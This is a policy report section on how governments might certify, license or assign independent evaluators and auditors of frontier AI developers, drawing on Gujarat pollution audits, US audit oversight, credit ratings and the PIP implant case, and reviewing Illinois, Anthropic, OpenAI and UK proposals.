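But a small business can accidentally become a provider under the AI Act, with all the duties that involves, if it uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose such as ranking job applicants. A three-person recruitment firm would then have to do the risk management and testing expected of a software company. Regulators should warn small businesses about this before December 2027, and make the EU database easy to search so that these businesses can find a registered hiring tool instead.

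## Which tier fits the evaluators and auditors of AI models?

Rules for frontier AI increasingly depend on outsiders who test a model or audit its developer. If the developer chooses and pays them, it can look for lenient ones. Evidence from other industries suggests that checking auditors' qualifications does little to solve this problem. Evaluators whose work the law relies on should need a licence, and somebody other than the developer should choose them.

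### A buyer who may not want quality

A developer buying an audit may be able to recognise good work but prefer a more lenient audit. Officials, the developer's customers and the public want the audit to be strict, but they don't hire the auditor. If certification produced a public list of the most rigorous evaluators, the developer could use it to avoid them. This weakens the usual case for certification, which is that buyers want good work but can't recognise it.

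Even an honest evaluator can feel pressure to soften its reports. If it has four clients that pay the same amount and one leaves after a harsh report, it loses a quarter of its income.

Shopping for a favourable evaluation can work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe and each evaluator, working independently, has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the developer can quietly hire several evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, its chance of getting a clean report rises from 20% with one evaluator to 49% with three and 67% with five.

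### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to send the state regulator a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement at 473 plants.

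On paper, the old system had strong safeguards. The regulator certified each four-person audit team, whose members needed relevant science or engineering degrees, and reviewed the certificate every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for false reports. Because plants had to use a certified auditor, the certificate was in effect a licence for this work.

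To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants under the old system met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, less than proper sampling would have cost at most of them, and some auditors probably took no readings at all.

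For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund. The colleges rechecked 20% of these auditors' readings without warning the plants. In the second year, those whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned more.

False reports that a plant was within the limits fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at plants in the new scheme, so they already had the skill to do a proper audit but had lacked a reason to under the old one.

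The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

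Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had been passive. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants, so plant owners had good reason to fear a bad report.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered.

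The bonus would be the hardest part to copy for AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the smoke again, but two good evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. A bonus for agreeing might lead them to use the same weak test. Random assignment and a common fund avoid this problem because neither depends on an agreed measurement.

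### Company auditors after 2002

Until 2002, audit firms in the United States reviewed each other's work. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Its registration is really a licence, because the board decides who may do these audits. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the SEC had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so.

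*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) examined whether investors trusted company accounts more after the board began inspecting auditors. If investors trust a company's accounts, its share price should react more strongly to unexpectedly high or low profits. The board inspected auditors at different times, so the study could compare clients of auditors already inspected with clients of those not yet inspected. Share prices did react more strongly after inspections.

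That is good evidence that inspections increased trust, but investors' trust is only an indirect sign that the accounts were more accurate. Two of the three researchers also held positions at the board, and they warn that they did not weigh the benefits against the costs.

DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public-company clients that left the market. They concluded that the firms that left were worse than those that stayed, because they had more often avoided reviews or broken the board's rules, and had done worse when reviewed. The new auditors of their former clients were also more likely to warn that a company might not survive.

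Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, looked instead at how often clients later had to correct their accounts, and how much of their reported profit came from accounting adjustments that managers can influence. On these measures, the auditors that left were no worse than the small firms that replaced them.

Both findings could be true, since a firm may be bad at following a regulator's procedures and still produce sound accounts. The studies agree that many small auditors left, but differ on whether their departure improved the accounts.

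The number of departures can also overstate how much auditing capacity a country loses. *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*, a working paper on the board's website, reports that the number of registered firms fell sharply after 2010, but most of those that left had done little public-company auditing. AI has far fewer specialists, so if a costly licence drove out three of a country's six capable evaluators, developers would notice the lost capacity.

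### Official approval and two failures

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators relied on credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. From 1975 the SEC recognised certain agencies, and financial rules gave special weight to their ratings. An unrecognised agency could still publish opinions, so recognition was a form of certification. But bond issuers chose and paid the recognised agencies that rated their bonds. In the years before the crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed.

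Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link inaccurate ratings to the agencies' business interests. One found that, at a single agency, the team monitoring complex debt products after their sale judged them more accurately than the more business-minded team that set the ratings. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

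Official recognition made this worse in one respect. Issuers needed a rating from a recognised agency even if investors didn't find it informative, so an agency could lose some credibility and still keep its customers. A law that makes developers buy an AI audit will guarantee demand in the same way.

The other failure involved a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. European law required PIP to get a certificate before selling them, but let it choose among private certifiers that governments had approved. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system for more than a decade. PIP knew in advance when the certifier would visit and hid the industrial silicone. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

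In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that something might be wrong. PIP's purchasing records could have provided that evidence, but its certifier didn't have to look at them. European law now requires surprise audits of these manufacturers at least once every five years.

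TÜV Rheinland had government approval but did not find the fraud. An AI auditor that visits on agreed dates and reads only the documents a developer has prepared could be just as easy to deceive.

### Illinois's audit law

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls.

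McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill's test of independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result. This would stop a developer from hiring a company it partly owns or offering a bonus for a clean report.

Certifying auditors would not stop a developer from replacing a strict one the following year. The Indian state of Gujarat certified every environmental audit team and limited how long a plant could keep the same auditor, but auditors still lied. The audit section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that had passed its first chamber, includes neither safeguard. It requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with experts in frontier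 AI safety, but the developer makes the initial decision about whether a firm qualifies. The bill would make audits compulsory without requiring auditors to be registered, certified or licensed.

The bill is better on disclosure. The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on the audit, list their conflicts of interest and describe the methods and information they used. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state. But in that version of the bill, even officials who ask for the report get a redacted one, and the developer is most likely to remove the parts a regulator would want to read if it suspected the audit was too lenient.

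The audit Illinois requires is also limited in scope. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm whether a developer did its own tests properly from those that apply independent methods. The Illinois audit is close to the first kind. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed its own safety plan even if the plan was too weak, much as a certifier of management procedures can.

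### What the companies propose

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* addresses "evaluator shopping" by suggesting that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Developers could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on a single client. Evaluators might also have to disclose their shareholdings and past jobs, and wait before going to work for a developer.

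Anthropic's example is close to the Gujarat trial, in which researchers judged auditors by a second set of measurements. But in Anthropic's example, evaluators would be judged by how well they argue in public, and a well-argued report can still miss a danger. An agency should therefore also repeat some of the tests, at least where the result is clear, such as whether a model can break into a particular computer system.

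Most of these ideas are only options, but Anthropic firmly recommends that each developer regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. If a legislature adopted that recommendation without the common fund and random assignment, a developer could still shop around for a lenient evaluator.

Under OpenAI's June 2026 plan, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, as in Illinois. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would also evaluate the most capable models before release. Because CAISI is a public body, developers couldn't choose a more lenient evaluator. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

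The Institute for Security and Technology points out that granting permission automatically when CAISI runs out of time would make the check weakest when CAISI was busiest. It suggests a limited extension instead. This would be sensible, though an understaffed agency might come to treat the extension as the normal deadline.

Private organisations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess developers' security, internal use of models and progress in using AI to build better AI. Despite the name, this certification would be licensing, because only certified organisations could carry out the legally required assessments. Anyone else could still test models for other purposes. The draft Great American AI Act similarly relies on federally licensed verifiers.

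| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the trial | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but little in practice |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A common fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| US company auditors since 2002 | The company | The company | A public board, through inspections |
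| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No routine check in the bill |
| Anthropic's options | An agency, at random in some cases | Possibly a common fund | An agency, through ratings |
| OpenAI's yearly audit | The developer | The developer | Not specified |
| OpenAI's test before release | Nobody, since CAISI does it | The government | Not specified |
| OpenAI's periodic assessments | Not specified | Not specified | CAISI, through certification |

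### The UK's three options

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers the whole market for checking AI systems, from hiring software to frontier models. It counts 524 companies employing about 12,500 people, though independent evaluators are a fairly small part of the market. Certificates of competence in the field already exist, but their quality is hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues one.

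To improve the AI assurance market, the UK government considered supporting certification or registration of individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as a test for bias, or accrediting the firms that do the work. It chose to start with the professionals. A group of industry and professional bodies would write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills evaluators need, and then work towards a certificate or register. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the professional body BCS now leads that part of the work.

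The UK government uses "registration" to mean that an official industry body has tested a person's skills and experience against professional standards. In this report's terms, that would be certification if people who hadn't passed could still do the work, and licensing if they couldn't. A register of conflicts of interest could start much sooner than either because nobody would need to write an exam first.

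The government's caution about certifying methods is reasonable. A certificate could lead people to think that experts agree on the best way to test a model when they don't, and it could discourage evaluators from changing a method that no longer works. Approval can also be slow. It takes six months to a year on average for cybersecurity products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme.

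The government also thought accreditation of firms was premature, because there are too few standards to accredit them against. Narrow schemes are already under way, such as the accreditation UKAS is developing for firms that certify companies' AI management under ISO/IEC 42001. This should help show that a certifier can check a company's procedures, but it won't show that the certifier can find a dangerous ability in a model.

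The roadmap is much stronger on skills than on incentives. It covers training and access to information at length, but none of its three options would change who chooses and pays the evaluator. A code of ethics might help a little. In Gujarat, though, qualified auditors who could lose their certificates still wrote false reports until the way they got their work changed.

### What each tier could do

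A register is the cheapest way to expose developers who hire several evaluators and publish only the most favorable report. Evaluators would list their owners, their income from each developer, and any staff who used to work for a developer or who own shares in one. Developers would file the name of each evaluator before the work began and the report when it ended. If a developer hired three evaluators and published one report, officials would know about the other two reports and could read them. California's planned registry of AI auditors could collect this information.

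Disclosure alone has limits because the field is small, and people who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. If every evaluator discloses past employment and large clients among these companies, readers learn that conflicts are common but have no better evaluator to choose.

Accreditation is more useful for judging competence, provided it tests what evaluators can find. An accreditor could build a model with ten hidden dangerous behaviours and ask each candidate to look for them. Finding eight would be better evidence of competence than a long list of degrees. The accreditor would have to change the hidden behaviours regularly, or candidates would learn to search only for those ten.

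A register and accreditation are probably enough for voluntary evaluations and audits. A bank that wants its own chatbot tested can use accreditation to choose a good evaluator, and a small firm without accreditation can still compete for the work.

There are strong reasons to require a licence for evaluators who carry out legally required audits of frontier models, and to let a regulator revoke it. If an evaluator misses a danger, third parties may suffer harm that a small firm or charity couldn't afford to compensate. Evaluators may also handle models without their safeguards, so a careless one could let a thief copy a version the developer would never have released. Anthropic recommends that evaluators' security match the sensitivity of their access.

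The licence should have few conditions. A regulator could require secure facilities, no serious conflicts of interest and a good result on the hidden-behaviour test. It should not require a particular degree or years of experience at an audit firm, because some of the best people at breaking into computer systems have neither. New evaluators could enter the market by first working alongside a licensed one.

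Even a good licence would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licence holder. For compulsory audits, a regulator should therefore assign the evaluator and pay it from a fund to which all large developers contribute. With only a few evaluators, random assignment would sometimes pair a developer with an evaluator that has a serious conflict of interest, so the regulator would need to exclude those pairings before drawing a name. The evaluator should also serve for a fixed term that the developer can't shorten.

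Under this arrangement, officials could reward friendly evaluators with a licence or punish a company they disliked by assigning it a hostile evaluator. They should therefore publish the ratings and how they assign evaluators, and let developers and evaluators appeal.

### Are there enough evaluators?

British firms told the government that they struggled to find people who understood machine learning, law and risk management. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a pool of qualified frontier auditors meaningfully exists. Business groups made a similar complaint about California's auditor bill. If a law requires audits before there are enough good auditors, some of the work will go to bad ones.

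Evaluating frontier AI takes far fewer people than evaluating the whole AI market. Suppose ten developers each publish a risk report every six months, and five specialists need two months to review one. Twenty reviews a year would take 200 person-months, or about 17 people working full time. If each developer also released six models a year that needed equally long reviews, that would take another 50 people. Such specialists are scarce and expensive, but a government or a small group of firms could plausibly recruit about 67 of them.

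The Institute for Security and Technology asks why the United States would build a private industry to audit roughly five companies. Private assessors make sense when a government has too many assessments to handle, as with cloud computing services. With so few developers, government evaluators might start sooner and would not depend on the companies for income. They could also more easily use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

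Government evaluators would need to pay enough to compete for staff with the companies they assess. They could also face political pressure. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's models based on a finding it never explained publicly, and relying only on government evaluators would make such a decision harder to challenge.

A mixed system would be safer, with private evaluators doing most of the reviews and government scientists repeating a sample, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Repeating a fifth of the 20 risk reviews above would add only four a year. A private evaluator that missed an obvious danger would be more likely to get caught, and if an official made a strange claim, an independent expert who had examined the same model could challenge it.

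Regulators should also phase in the licence. In the first year or two, they could register evaluators, pay several teams to test the same models and compare what each found. The UK's £11 million fund for new ways of testing AI could support similar work. Regulators would then have evidence about which teams were good at the job when licensing began, and the government could delay the stricter requirements if too few teams passed.

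### Access to the models

A skilled and independent evaluator can still fail if the developer doesn't give it enough access. Some evaluations require only documents, but others may require the model's training data or weights. Developers worry about losing trade secrets, and evaluators often can't say in advance exactly what they will need.

The Illinois bill gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder to check the auditors' work later. A better rule would let auditors keep a sealed record on the developer's premises that the state could open in a dispute.

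Anthropic's proposal would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, and let them ask questions. Evaluators could generally publish their findings, including complaints about how the developer had treated them, as long as they protected confidential information. If they needed the developer's permission to publish, the developer could stop them from warning anyone about a bad result.

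The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tested secure computing environments in which an outsider can examine a model without taking a copy. If these work well, an evaluator could examine a model closely with less risk of theft.

A developer that controls access can also influence an evaluator it neither chose nor paid. It can answer a friendly evaluator's questions in a day and a strict one's in six weeks. Every audit report should therefore list what the evaluator asked for, when it arrived and what the developer refused. The regulator should be able to order the developer to provide any missing access and extend the audit until the evaluator gets it.
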